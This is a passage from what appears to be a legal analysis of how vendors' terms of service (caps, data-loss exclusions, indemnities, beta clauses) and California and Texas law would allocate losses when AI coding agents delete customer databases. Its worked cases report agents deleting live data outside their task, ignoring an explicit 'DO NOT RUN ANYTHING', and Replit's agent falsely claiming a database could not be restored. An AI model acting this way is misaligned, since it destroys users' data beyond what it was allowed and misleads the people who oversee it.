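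On that reasoning, whether lost data counts as direct loss depends on how closely it was connected to the job. William Baude would have the best case, because the lecture notes that disappeared were the files he had asked Claude to edit. Jason Lemkin's case would also be strong, because Replit both sold the agent and hosted the database. PocketOS would have more difficulty, because its agent's task was in staging and was not supposed to affect the live data.

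Oddly, the further an agent strays from its task, the more easily the vendor can call the damage consequential and exclude it. A court could avoid that result by treating harmless operation as part of what the customer bought. That would be sensible for a product that runs commands on its own, but *Silverpop* weighs against it.

### How the exclusions treat lost data

Whether lost data counts as direct or indirect loss matters only if the exclusion treats the two differently. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude both kinds. Anysphere's business contract is narrower, but it also excludes loss of data, revenues or profits "whether direct or indirect". PocketOS could argue that staff time spent rebuilding a database is an expense and not a "loss of data", but that is a strained reading.

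OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals, exclude indirect and consequential damages, "including damages for loss of profits, goodwill, use, or data". A user could argue that "including" only gives examples of indirect loss, so direct loss of data remains recoverable. OpenAI would answer that it listed data to exclude it. The user's reading is at least plausible, and a court might well resolve the ambiguity against OpenAI because it drafted the terms.

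Anthropic's business terms list lost data among the excluded damages, with the same ambiguity. But the customer also agrees that neither party counts as the drafter, which is meant to stop a court from resolving the ambiguity against Anthropic. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement mentions lost profits but not lost data, so a business could recover the cost of rebuilding its data if a court classed that cost as direct damages. Anysphere's terms for individuals don't name data in their exclusion either, but they make users who turn on automatic execution responsible for data loss.

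Some clauses about data cover less than they appear to. OpenAI's terms for individual users do not warrant that "content" will be secure or "not lost or altered", but they define content as what the user puts into the service and what comes out. That would not obviously cover a database on another company's servers that never passed through the service. Anysphere's business contract makes customers responsible for backing up their data and denies liability for its destruction, but it defines that data as material they submit or transmit to the service. PocketOS kept its database at Railway, so the clause might not cover it, though the general exclusion of lost data would still apply.

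### Which terms and which cap

Two people running the same agent can have different damage caps, depending on how they pay for it. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms to Claude Code on the Team and Enterprise plans and through the API. The consumer terms therefore apply to a freelance programmer who uses a Max plan for paid work.

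OpenAI makes a similar distinction for Codex, its coding agent. The *Terms of Use* cover individual accounts, while the *Services Agreement* covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Business, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's service terms supplement both documents and prevail over them in a conflict.

Anysphere's individual terms apply to Cursor, now called Grok Build, unless the user is working for a company that has signed the business agreement. On 4 December 2026, Anysphere was still posting that agreement in its own name, under a banner announcing the new product name. SpaceXSI, the SpaceX unit behind Grok, has separate consumer and enterprise terms, so someone who uses both Grok and Grok Build may have accepted two sets of terms from one corporate group.

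| Terms | Date | Cap | Exception to the cap for gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | In force since 8 October 2025 | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None |
| OpenAI, consumer | In force since 1 January 2026 | Twelve months' fees for the service concerned or $100, whichever is greater | None |
| Anysphere, individual | Undated, as posted in September 2026 | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None |
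| Anthropic, business | Undated, as posted in November 2026 | Twelve months' fees | None |
| OpenAI, business | In force since 1 January 2026 | Twelve months' fees | Yes |
| Anysphere, business | Undated, as posted in November 2026 | Twelve months' fees | Yes |

Other large vendors have used similar terms. Amazon's general agreement for AWS has long limited its liability to twelve months' fees for the service concerned. Google's general terms of May 2024 capped its liability to business users at the greater of $500 or 125% of twelve months' fees, but did not limit liability for gross negligence. GitHub's general terms traditionally excluded all liability for loss of data, profits and use, and set no cap amount. In the August 2025 terms that Treude compared, Replit warned that its service might contain errors and disclaimed responsibility for the resulting loss.

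Each cap in the table applies to all claims combined, not to each incident. If Anthropic paid a user $1,000 for one deletion, that payment would count toward the cap if the agent later deleted something else. The business caps limit what each side can owe the other, with exceptions such as indemnities, while the consumer caps limit only what the provider can owe.

The two business contracts that mention gross negligence treat it differently. In OpenAI's May 2025 version, neither the cap nor the exclusion of consequential loss applied to gross negligence. ConductAtlas also quotes the exception to the cap from the 2026 text. Anysphere's contract makes an exception only to the cap, so the exclusion of lost data still applies. Even where the terms contain no exception, a court may refuse to let a company excuse its own gross negligence.

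### Beta features

Providers often promise even less for features they label as beta, or still in testing. Anysphere accepts "no liability whatsoever" for beta services in both its individual and its business terms. ConductAtlas quotes a similar clause from OpenAI's current business terms. If a court enforced these clauses, the customer would get nothing, not even the capped amount. In an undated enterprise agreement, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, warns that beta offerings could cause "corruption or loss of data" and leaves that risk with the customer.

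These clauses matter because vendors often release new agent features as betas. *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the redesigned window for managing agents was in open beta. If an agent started from that window deleted a database, Anysphere could argue that the loss arose "in connection with" a beta service. The customer could reply that only the window was in beta, not the agent. Anysphere's terms require it to designate beta services clearly, so a label that covered only the window would help the customer.

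### A $50,000 loss

If a user has paid $200 a month for at least a year when an agent destroys data worth $50,000, Anthropic's consumer cap would be $1,200 (6 × $200) and OpenAI's would be $2,400 (12 × $200).

| Customer | Terms | Cap | Share of a $50,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free user | Anthropic or OpenAI, consumer | $100 | 0.2% |
| User paying $200 a month | Anthropic, consumer | $1,200 | 2.4% |
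| User paying $200 a month | OpenAI, consumer | $2,400 | 4.8% |
| Business paying $3,000 a month | Anthropic, OpenAI or Anysphere, business | $36,000 | 72% |

These figures are upper limits, and the user must still prove a claim. If a court enforced Anthropic's exclusion of direct damages in full, the $200-a-month user would recover nothing. The $1,200 cap matters only if the law makes Anthropic liable despite that exclusion. OpenAI's consumer terms do not exclude direct damages, so its user would have a better chance of recovering the full $2,400, but only if the court rejected OpenAI's broad reading of the words about lost data.

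New subscribers are worse off because both formulas count what the user has already paid. Someone who subscribed two months before the deletion would have a cap of $400 under either company's terms. For the consumer cap to cover the whole $50,000, a user would need to pay about $8,333 a month under Anthropic's formula or $4,167 under OpenAI's.

The business caps have no $100 minimum. Under the commercial terms, a start-up that used free credits and paid Anthropic nothing in the past year would have a cap of zero, which is lower than the cap for a consumer who pays nothing.

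For a business with a higher cap, the exclusions become more important. Suppose the company paying $3,000 a month loses $30,000 rebuilding its database and $20,000 in profits. OpenAI's May 2025 wording would probably exclude the lost profits. If a court classed the rebuilding cost as a direct loss, the company could recover all $30,000, which is below the $36,000 cap. Under Anthropic's business terms, the company could recover $30,000 or almost nothing, depending on whether the exclusion for lost data also covers direct losses.

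Under Anysphere's business contract, the customer would probably recover neither the $30,000 nor the $20,000. Proving gross negligence would remove the $36,000 cap but not the exclusion of lost data and profits. Under OpenAI's May 2025 version, the same proof would remove both the cap and the exclusion, and the customer could claim the full $50,000.

Anysphere's individual and business terms also limit the time customers have to sue to one year for federal claims and two years for state-law claims, counted from the date of the event. Two years is generally the shortest period the parties can agree on under Texas law, which governs both contracts.

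## Indemnities and the chain of contracts between customer, tool, model and host

An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's losses. A liability cap limits what the provider owes the customer, while an indemnity in the provider's favour can leave the customer owing the provider. Suppose a freelance programmer on a $200-a-month Claude plan runs the agent on a client's server, and it deletes the client's data. The client, who never accepted Anthropic's terms, sues Anthropic and wins $50,000, and Anthropic spends $30,000 on lawyers. If the indemnity in Anthropic's consumer terms applied in full, the freelancer would owe Anthropic $80,000. If the freelancer sued Anthropic over the same deletion, the cap would limit the claim to $1,200.

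There is no cap on what the freelancer owes. Businesses' indemnities are also uncapped under Anthropic's terms, Anysphere's terms and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's terms.

### What customers agree to cover

Anthropic's consumer terms make the user cover any loss arising from "access to, use of, or alleged use of" the service or its Actions, even if the user did nothing wrong. Anthropic can also take over the defence of a claim with its own lawyers, and the indemnity includes reasonable legal fees. Anysphere reserves a similar right for Cursor, but its individual terms say it will do so "at our own expense".

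OpenAI's consumer terms require users to indemnify the company only if they are "a business or organization", and only against claims by third parties. A student whose agent wrecks a shared university server would owe OpenAI nothing under that clause. A freelancer's position is less clear, since one person working for pay could count as a business.

Other vendors' indemnities differ in what they cover. Treude quotes a Replit clause from August 2025 that covers any loss Replit incurs "as a result of your use of the platform". JetBrains, which makes programming editors, requires users to cover claims about their inputs and outputs, and a command that deletes a database is arguably an output. Treude groups Replit with Cursor because both move considerable litigation risk to the user. But Cursor's clause covers misuse, violations of the terms or the law, and inputs that infringe other people's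 rights, while Replit's applies even if the user did everything properly. If Replit's wording had governed Jason Lemkin's account, and an executive whose record the agent deleted had sued Replit, Replit could have asked Lemkin to pay.

| Terms | Losses the customer covers | Losses the provider covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | Any use of the service or its Actions | None |
| OpenAI, consumer | Third-party claims from any use, if the user is a business or organization | None |
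| Anysphere, individual | Misuse, violations, and inputs that infringe others' rights | None |
| Anthropic, business | Third-party claims about inputs or forbidden uses | Intellectual property claims |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Third-party claims about violations, the customer's applications, inputs or outputs | Intellectual property claims |
| Anysphere, business | Third-party claims about infringing data or use that violates the agreement | Intellectual property claims |

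An individual on a low-cost Claude plan gives Anthropic a broader indemnity than a business customer does. The business covers only claims about its inputs and forbidden uses, but the individual covers claims over any use. Anthropic could try to broaden the business's indemnity by arguing that every action an agent takes is "related to" an input, because an input started the job. The business would answer that a claim over a deletion concerns what the model did with the input.

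Failing to supervise an agent can also trigger an indemnity. OpenAI's service terms require users to provide oversight suited to the task. If a business let an agent work unsupervised on a client's database and the client sued OpenAI, OpenAI could argue that the lack of oversight violated the agreement and demand that the business pay. Anysphere could try the same argument against a customer who turned on automatic execution without arranging safeguards.

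An intrusion raises a similar problem. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using Actions to gain unauthorized access to any system, and users promise that directing Claude to act will not violate the law. If an agent broke into a system on its own initiative, the user could argue that they hadn't directed it to do so. That would be a good defense against an alleged violation, but it wouldn't release the user from an indemnity that covers all use.

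Courts restrict indemnities when the protected company was careless. Texas courts require an indemnity, like a release, to state specifically that it covers the protected party's own negligence, a rule from *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987). Neither of Anysphere's indemnities does. In California, whose law governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer terms, courts usually don't extend a general indemnity to the protected party's active negligence. The client in the opening example would probably have had to prove Anthropic negligent to win, which would also give the freelancer a strong defence against paying the $50,000. The freelancer faces more risk if the client's claim fails or settles, because Anthropic could then ask the freelancer for its legal costs, and no court would have found Anthropic at fault.

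### What providers cover in return

Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere all indemnify business customers against claims that the product infringes someone's intellectual property, but none promises to cover claims over destroyed data or a break-in. If Anysphere's Cursor reproduced a competitor's code in a customer's product and the competitor sued, Anysphere would generally have to defend the customer, but it has no such duty if its agent deletes the records of the customer's clients.

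These promises began as a response to copyright risk. Anthropic announced its version on 19 December 2023, according to Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Anthropic's promise expressly covers claims about its training data. Customers can't inspect that data or judge whether the provider had the right to use it, so the provider is the natural party to bear the risk.

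Responsibility for deletions is more mixed. The provider trains the model and may design the software around it, but the customer chooses the permissions and keeps the backups. A provider that covered every deletion would be insuring customers who had no backups. That is a good reason to attach conditions to an indemnity, but not obviously a reason to refuse one altogether. Anthropic's intellectual property indemnity already excludes claims to the extent they arise from the customer's inputs or modifications.

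Some infrastructure companies accept liability for more than intellectual property. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, included a customer contract in the filings for its stock-market listing. In it, CoreWeave promises to defend the customer against third-party claims over a "Security Incident", except to the extent that the customer or its users caused the incident. The clause might not help with a deletion that an agent carried out using the customer's valid credentials.

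Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* also appears to go further than the AI providers' standard terms. In its summary of the agreement, Railway says it contains reciprocal indemnities for intellectual property claims and "third-party damages". In its summary of the ordinary terms, Railway mentions only the customer's duty to defend Railway against certain claims.

### Losing an indemnity by ignoring safety features

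OpenAI's indemnity for output, which covers API and enterprise customers, doesn't apply if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features. A company therefore has a reason to turn these features on and keep records showing that it did. It also has a reason to control the settings centrally, because the whole company could lose its protection through one employee's choice.

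The condition does little to prevent destructive actions. OpenAI's indemnity covers only infringement, so a company that carefully restricts its agent's permissions is still not covered for a claim over deleted data. The condition also favours OpenAI if it releases many optional features, because each relevant feature a customer fails to adopt gives OpenAI another possible ground for refusing to pay. The word "relevant" limits these grounds, since a setting that requires approval before deleting files has little to do with copyright.

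Anysphere's version lacks that word. Its business customers lose the indemnity for the agent's suggestions if they have disabled, evaded or interfered with "any content filters, restrictions, or other safety systems" in the service. Under a literal reading, a customer who bypassed a block on destructive commands could lose its protection against an unrelated copyright claim. Turning on automatic execution would by itself give Anysphere a weaker basis for refusing to pay, because it offers that feature and the agreement allows it.

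Anthropic's published business terms contain no equivalent condition. OpenAI also excludes beta services from its indemnities, so a customer who tries an early release is not covered even if it uses the safety features carefully.

A provider could use the same approach for deletions, for example by covering claims from a customer's clients if the customer had kept approvals on and stored a recent backup elsewhere. The customer would then have a financial reason to take those precautions, and the provider would still bear the risk of its agent bypassing them.

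### PocketOS's claims, contract by contract

The day after the deletion, Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted legal counsel. The extent of the claims it could bring depends on several separate contracts. Their actual terms can only be inferred from the published versions, because PocketOS may have accepted earlier wording and a large customer like Anysphere probably negotiated its own agreement with Anthropic.

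The car rental firms would claim first against PocketOS, which had promised them a working service. If PocketOS capped its liability at the fees each firm had paid, the newest firms would have had the lowest caps. They were also among the worst affected at first, because the restored backup had no records of firms that had joined in the previous three months, although PocketOS's payment system was still billing them.

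PocketOS would then seek compensation from Anysphere. Without an indemnity for deletions, it would have to claim whatever it paid the rental firms as part of its own damages. Courts would probably class those payments as consequential loss, which both of Anysphere's contracts exclude. Even if PocketOS overcame the exclusion, the cap would limit the total it could recover.

Proof of gross negligence would remove the cap under the business contract, and Crane's account contains some evidence of it. Crane writes that in December 2025 a Cursor team member acknowledged a "critical bug" in Plan Mode, which is meant to keep an agent from making changes. An agent had deleted files after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The acknowledgment would help show that Anysphere knew its agents could ignore a prohibition. But Crane doesn't say that PocketOS was using Plan Mode, and one known bug is far from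 proof of gross negligence in a different feature.

PocketOS would have a separate claim against Railway for deleting the volume without confirmation. It could quote the first reply from Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway would point out that the token was valid. According to Railway's own summary, its standard terms also include caps on damages, arbitration and a waiver of class actions. Vercel's revised terms define "Third-Party Tools" to include any outside automation, whether or not it uses AI, so a coding agent falls in the same category as an ordinary script.

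If Anysphere had to pay PocketOS, it could try to recover the money from Anthropic. Anthropic's published business terms contain no promise about how the model performs and no indemnity for deletions. Anysphere could still allege negligence, subject to the terms' exclusions and a cap of one year's fees. A vendor that builds its agent on OpenAI's models could be in a worse position. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires customers to indemnify it for claims related to "Customer Applications", meaning products that connect to its API. A coding agent is such a product, so the vendor could have to pay OpenAI's losses even when the model contributed to the failure.

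The caps also work in sequence. Let F be the rental firms' total loss and P PocketOS's own loss. Let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be the caps on what PocketOS owes the firms, what Anysphere owes PocketOS and what Anthropic owes Anysphere. If every claim succeeded and no exclusion applied, the amounts recovered at each step would be at most:

R₁ = min(F, C₁)

R₂ = min(R₁ + P, C₂)

R₃ = min(R₂, C₃)

In an invented example, the firms lose $40,000, and PocketOS's contracts cap their combined claims at $20,000. PocketOS loses another $30,000 itself, and Anysphere's terms cap PocketOS's claim at $1,200. The firms recover $20,000 from PocketOS, which recovers $1,200 from Anysphere. Of the $70,000 total, the firms bear $20,000, PocketOS bears $48,800, and Anysphere and Anthropic bear $1,200 between them. The cap between Anysphere and Anthropic is probably very high, but it doesn't matter here because Anysphere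 can't pass on more than it paid. A low cap early in the chain protects every company further along, at least against claims passed from one contract to the next.

The firms could avoid those caps by suing Anysphere or Anthropic directly in tort, if the law allowed the claim. The indemnities could then shift the cost back to PocketOS. Anthropic might demand payment from Anysphere, arguing that the claim related to a user's inputs, and Anysphere might demand payment from PocketOS for misusing Cursor. There would be no cap on what PocketOS owed Anysphere under the indemnity, although PocketOS's own claim against Anysphere would be capped.

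Anysphere would have to show misuse or a violation, and the facts are disputed. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says PocketOS ran the agent against live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. Crane says the task was in staging and that PocketOS was using Cursor for its ordinary purpose. The Texas rule on negligence would also prevent Anysphere from passing on the cost of its own carelessness.

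PocketOS would probably also have to pursue Anysphere and Railway separately. Anysphere's current terms send disputes to courts in two Texas counties, while Railway's call for arbitration. Anysphere could blame Railway's missing confirmation step in court, and Railway could blame Cursor's guardrails in arbitration. A finding in one case wouldn't necessarily bind the defendant in the other, so PocketOS could lose both even if each tribunal thought one of the two companies was mainly at fault.

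### Whether there is a contract with the model provider

Cline's terms show why a customer in PocketOS's position may have no contract with the model provider. When users use API keys supplied by Cline, the model providers treat Cline as their direct customer, and the users have no contract with them "unless you separately establish one". PocketOS would have had such a contract for this agent if it had connected Cursor to the model with its own Anthropic key.

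A customer who buys access to a model through a cloud company can end up with contracts with both that company and the model's seller. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says that some models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, come with the seller's own license.

If PocketOS had no contract with Anthropic, it would not have agreed to indemnify Anthropic or to accept its liability cap. If PocketOS could bring a tort claim, Anthropic would need another basis for limiting damages, which might be a contract between PocketOS and another company.

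### Suppliers as third-party beneficiaries

Normally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. One exception is a third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom the parties intended to benefit. For instance, the person named in a life insurance policy can sue if the insurer refuses to pay, even though someone else bought the policy. Providers use this exception to let their suppliers rely on the disclaimers that users accept.

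Anthropic's consumer terms extend the warranty disclaimers and damage limits to its affiliates, licensors, distributors and service providers. If a company that hosts Claude contributed to a deletion, it could ask a court to apply those limits to a user's claim, although the same terms state that the user has no contract with that company. OpenAI's consumer terms give affiliates, suppliers, licensors and distributors similar protection. Its May 2025 business agreement mentions affiliates and licensors in its limits on liability but states that there are no intended third-party beneficiaries.

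Anysphere's current business contract gives model providers more protection if they are Anysphere's affiliates. It disclaims warranties on behalf of all "Key Technology Providers", which include the companies that supply its AI models. But it gives Anysphere's affiliates the right to enforce its limits on liability and expressly denies that right to everyone else. Affiliates, among which the contract names SpaceXAI LLC, also share Anysphere's liability cap and benefit from the customer's indemnity.

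If an agent sold by Anysphere deleted a database today while running a SpaceXAI model, SpaceXAI could rely on the liability cap in the customer's contract with Anysphere. If the agent was running Claude, Anthropic apparently couldn't. The customer would still have to establish a tort claim against Anthropic, but the contract wouldn't cap Anthropic's liability. PocketOS's case arose before SpaceX bought Anysphere, so the affiliate clause may not have existed in this form.

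Cline's indemnity is broader than Anysphere's. It protects Cline's "suppliers" and "licensors" as well as Cline, and covers any claim arising from the user's use of the service. A model provider such as Anthropic could plausibly call itself a supplier, so a user with no direct contract with Anthropic might have promised to pay its losses, though the terms don't make clear whether Anthropic could enforce that promise.

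### Open-source agents

Many coding agents are open source, so anyone may copy, change and share their code under a public license, often the MIT License or the Apache License 2.0. Both licenses supply the software "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. The MIT disclaimer covers claims in contract, tort or otherwise. The Apache License makes an exception for liability that the law requires, such as for deliberate and grossly negligent acts. It also makes users responsible for deciding whether the software suits their purpose.

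Neither license makes an ordinary user indemnify the authors. The Apache License requires an indemnity only from people who redistribute the software and choose to offer their own warranty or accept additional liability. They must protect the other contributors from any resulting claims. Cline publishes its agent's source code under the Apache License, but its terms of service for the extensions it distributes add the much broader indemnity described above. Someone who builds the program from the public code, without using Cline's services, has a good argument that only the license applies.

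A user who downloads an agent for free usually has no seller to sue. The implied warranties in the Uniform Commercial Code arise from a sale, and a free download normally isn't one. A negligence claim remains possible, but the user might have to identify which of many volunteers wrote the faulty part, overcome the disclaimer, and collect from someone who may have little money. The European Union's product liability rules also largely exempt free open-source software when its authors supply it outside a business.

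Free agents often still depend on a paid model. The user buys an API key from a model provider and enters it into the agent. This gives the user a direct contract with the provider, which PocketOS may have lacked. Anthropic applies its business contract to these users, so even a hobbyist promises to indemnify Anthropic for claims about inputs or forbidden uses.

If the agent deletes a database, the model provider can argue that it only returned text and that someone else's software ran the command. That software's developers can answer that they gave it away without promising anything. The user has paid only the model provider, which has the better argument that it didn't carry out the deletion. If the model is also free and runs on the user's own computer, the user has paid for neither the software nor the model.

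## When United States law refuses to enforce a disclaimer

A user who loses $50,000 and faces a $1,200 cap can recover more if a court refuses to enforce the cap. American courts can refuse on several grounds, ranging from a badly designed sign-up page to gross negligence by the provider. Lawyers mostly have to infer from older cases how these grounds would apply to an agent's deletion. PocketOS contacted lawyers after it lost its database, but the published accounts of the four deletions described earlier mention no lawsuit or award.

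### Why judges seldom see these disputes

Many technology companies' terms require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker hears the dispute instead of a court. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce most of these agreements. An award to a customer over a deleted database would usually stay private and wouldn't set a binding precedent for later disputes. Courts rarely overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong.

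Companies usually add a class-action waiver, which stops customers from combining their claims in one lawsuit. California's courts used to treat many such waivers in consumer contracts as unconscionable. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Arbitration Act overrides that rule. For years, OpenAI's consumer terms have combined arbitration with a class waiver for American users, who get a short period to opt out.

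Anthropic's consumer terms contain neither clause. They send disputes to the state or federal courts in San Francisco, so a Claude user could sue in public and try to represent a class. But a class action for damages generally requires that the members' common questions outweigh their individual ones, and each deletion involves different instructions, permissions and backups. A complaint about a safety claim that every customer saw in an advertisement would fit a class action better than a complaint about the deletions.

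Cost keeps many of the remaining claims out of court. Each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. If a case takes 100 hours at $400 an hour, a user who recovers the full $50,000 keeps $10,000. If the court enforces the cap, the user recovers $1,200 and loses $38,800 overall. California's small claims courts let an individual claim up to $12,500 without a lawyer, and a corporation up to $6,250. Small claims court might suit a freelancer who lost a week's work, but its judgments set no precedent either.

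### Whether the customer agreed to the terms

A customer can argue that it never accepted the cap. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a site must give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, and that the user must do something, such as click a button, that unambiguously shows agreement. The court refused to enforce an arbitration clause because the site had mentioned its terms in tiny gray type.

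Anthropic's terms state that users agree to them "by accessing our Services". Access alone would be weak evidence of agreement, but a sign-up page with a clear notice beside the button would normally be enough. Most people who use a coding agent have created an account, so the argument that a user never agreed to the terms will usually fail.

A customer has a better chance of avoiding terms that the provider added after signup. Anthropic's terms treat continued use as acceptance of newly posted terms. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), however, a federal appeals court held that a telephone customer was not bound by terms the company had changed on its website without telling him. The court said customers don't have to keep checking a contract for changes. Someone who opened an account before a provider added its clauses on agents could argue that the older terms still apply, unless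 the provider sent a notice.

A customer who shows that there was no contract also loses any promises the contract contained, and has to sue in tort.

### Unconscionability

California courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but the customer must show both procedural and substantive unconscionability. Procedural unconscionability concerns how the contract was made, such as whether one party had no chance to negotiate or the term was hidden. Substantive unconscionability concerns whether the term itself is unreasonably one-sided. Under *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), the harsher the term, the less evidence of unfair process the customer needs, and vice versa.

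An individual Claude user has some evidence of both. The terms are a standard form that the user can't negotiate, although Anthropic printed the disclaimers in capitals and the user could have chosen a competitor. Anthropic excludes all damages but sets no limit on the user's indemnity. The user also agrees that Anthropic can get a court order against certain violations without proving damage, and waives claims under the laws of other jurisdictions. A court could reasonably find that combination one-sided.

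Businesses can also defeat a disclaimer. In *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a farming company bought tomato-processing equipment that could not handle its crop, under a printed form that disclaimed warranties and excluded consequential damages. The California Court of Appeal refused to enforce either clause. It was especially wary of shifting a risk to the buyer when only the seller could avoid it. That reasoning would help a customer whose agent ignored an express prohibition, though less so if the customer had left a token with broad permissions where the agent could use it.

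Courts more often enforce such exclusions between businesses. In *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems* (2012), the same court upheld an exclusion of consequential damages and lost profits in a dispute over a study of food disinfection equipment.

A user who wins may still recover little, because a court can strike one term and enforce the rest. If it struck only Anthropic's exclusion of direct damages, the $1,200 cap would still apply, and the user would have to defeat that too to recover more.

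### Mortenson and the known bug

In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), the court enforced a cap on Timberline's liability even though the company already knew about the bug in its program. Mortenson, a construction contractor, used the program to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. The program repeatedly displayed an error message that day, but Mortenson submitted the bid it produced. After winning the contract, Mortenson learned that its bid was about $1.95 million too low. Timberline had already sent a newer version to some other customers.

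The license that came with the software limited Timberline's liability to the fee. Mortenson argued that it had never agreed to the license and that the limit was unconscionable. The Washington Supreme Court rejected both arguments because Mortenson could have read the terms before using the program and such limits were common in the software business.

Similar reasoning would apply to PocketOS, so proof that a vendor knew its agent sometimes deleted databases might not defeat the cap on a warranty claim. But Mortenson sued for breach of warranty, and a customer who can prove fraud or gross negligence has stronger grounds for challenging the cap.

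### California Civil Code section 1668

California law governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer terms, so section 1668 of the state's Civil Code, enacted in 1872, applies to them. Under that section, it is against public policy for a contract to exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, willful injury to a person or property, or violation of law. California courts applying the section give a disclaimer less effect the worse the conduct it covers.

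| Provider's conduct | Will a California court enforce a clause limiting liability? | Leading case |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract, even a deliberate one | Usually, unless the clause is unconscionable | *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) |
| Ordinary negligence | Usually, unless the contract affects the public interest | *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963) |
| Gross negligence | Generally not | *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) |
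| Willful injury | No | *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) |

*Tunkl* concerned a hospital that made patients sign away negligence claims before it would treat them. The court looked at six factors, including whether the service is a practical necessity and whether customers can pay more for protection against negligence. A coding agent meets some of these factors, since providers offer it to the public on standard terms and don't sell that protection. But it is not a necessity in the way a hospital is, so a court would probably enforce a disclaimer of ordinary negligence.

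The newest of these cases decided whether section 1668 applies to a clause that only limits damages. New England Country Foods sold a barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's and hired VanLaw to make it. Their contract excluded lost profits and capped each side's liability at up to two years' revenue. New England alleged that VanLaw secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it directly to Trader Joe's, and sought $6 million in lost profits and punitive damages. A federal trial court dismissed the case because of the contract, and the appeals court asked the California Supreme Court how to interpret section 1668.

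In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc*, Liu (2025) wrote for a unanimous court that a limit on damages for willful injury is as invalid as a full release. Otherwise, companies could negotiate in advance what they would pay for harming someone on purpose. The rule applies even between businesses that bargained over the clause. The clause in this contract began "To the extent allowed by applicable law", and Anthropic's begins in a similar way, so that wording doesn't make Anthropic's clause enforceable for willful injury.

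The ruling also means that section 1668 doesn't void a limit on liability if the defendant only broke a contract, even deliberately. To use the section against a cap, the customer must show that the company violated a duty independent of the contract, such as the duty not to defraud people. If PocketOS complained only that Cursor had not performed as its documentation promised, *VanLaw* would leave the cap in place.

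#### Willful injury

Section 1668 applies to the responsibility of a person or company for its own willful conduct. An agent is neither, so a court would look at what people at the provider knew and intended, even if the deletion looks deliberate because the agent first produced text about why it should delete the data. Hardly any provider wants its agent to delete a customer's database, so the willful-conduct ground will almost never succeed.

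#### Violation of law

Section 1668 also covers negligent violations of law, but the customer must identify a law that the provider broke. Liu discussed *CAZA Drilling v. TEG Oil & Gas* (2006), in which the owners of an oil well that blew out could not identify one, and the court enforced the limit on liability. California's computer crime statute allows civil claims for deleting data without permission, but only if the defendant acted knowingly.

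The Consumers Legal Remedies Act could be more useful. It forbids false claims about what a product can do and voids any waiver of its protections. But it covers only goods and services bought for personal, family or household use, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a good or a service. The Act would not help PocketOS, and William Baude might struggle to use it because the files he lost were teaching materials.

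If California passed a law requiring agents to ask for confirmation before deleting live data, a provider that carelessly broke it could not rely on its disclaimer in a lawsuit over that violation, even if the law did not mention disclaimers.

#### Fraud and concealment

To prove fraud, the customer must show that the provider knowingly made a false statement, or hid an important fact it had a duty to disclose, and that the customer relied on this and lost money. *Klein v. Asgrow Seed* (1966), which Liu also discussed, is a close analogy. A seller marketed tomato seed as early-maturing although it knew late-maturing seed was mixed in, and farmers lost half a field. The court held that a clause limiting damages to the seed's price didn't apply, and would have been void if it had.

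A vendor would be in a similar position if it advertised a guardrail even though its own tests showed that agents regularly bypassed it. If the vendor believed the guardrail worked, an ordinary failure would not be fraud. The false statement by Replit's agent that Jason Lemkin could not restore his database would not be fraud either, unless someone at Replit knew that the agent produced such statements and let it continue.

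Providers also warn that agents make mistakes, which makes concealment harder to prove. A general warning is a poor defense if the provider knew about a specific fault. Even then, the customer must show a fraud separate from the broken promise, and the fraud claim in *Food Safety* failed for lack of one.

### Gross negligence

For most customers, gross negligence is the most realistic ground for recovering more than a liability cap allows. In *City of Santa Barbara*, a 14-year-old girl drowned at a city summer camp for children with developmental disabilities. Her mother had signed a release covering all negligence. The California Supreme Court held that an advance agreement generally can't release a party from liability for gross negligence, which it defined as a lack of "even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct.

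That case concerned a full release, and *VanLaw* concerned willful injury, so neither decides whether a liability cap is enforceable against a claim of gross negligence. Liu's opinion strongly suggests that it isn't, because the opinion relies on cases that treat caps and releases alike. Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer caps contain no exception for gross negligence, but a California court would probably refuse to enforce them if the provider had been grossly negligent.

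Texas law, which governs Anysphere's terms, is less favorable to customers. The state's lower appeals courts have disagreed about whether a contract can excuse gross negligence in advance. In *Bombardier Aerospace v. SPEP Aircraft Holdings* (2019), the Texas Supreme Court enforced a waiver of punitive damages between sophisticated businesses even though a jury had found fraud. Texas also defines gross negligence more narrowly when a plaintiff seeks punitive damages, requiring that the defendant knew about an extreme risk and went ahead anyway.

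#### What would count for an agent

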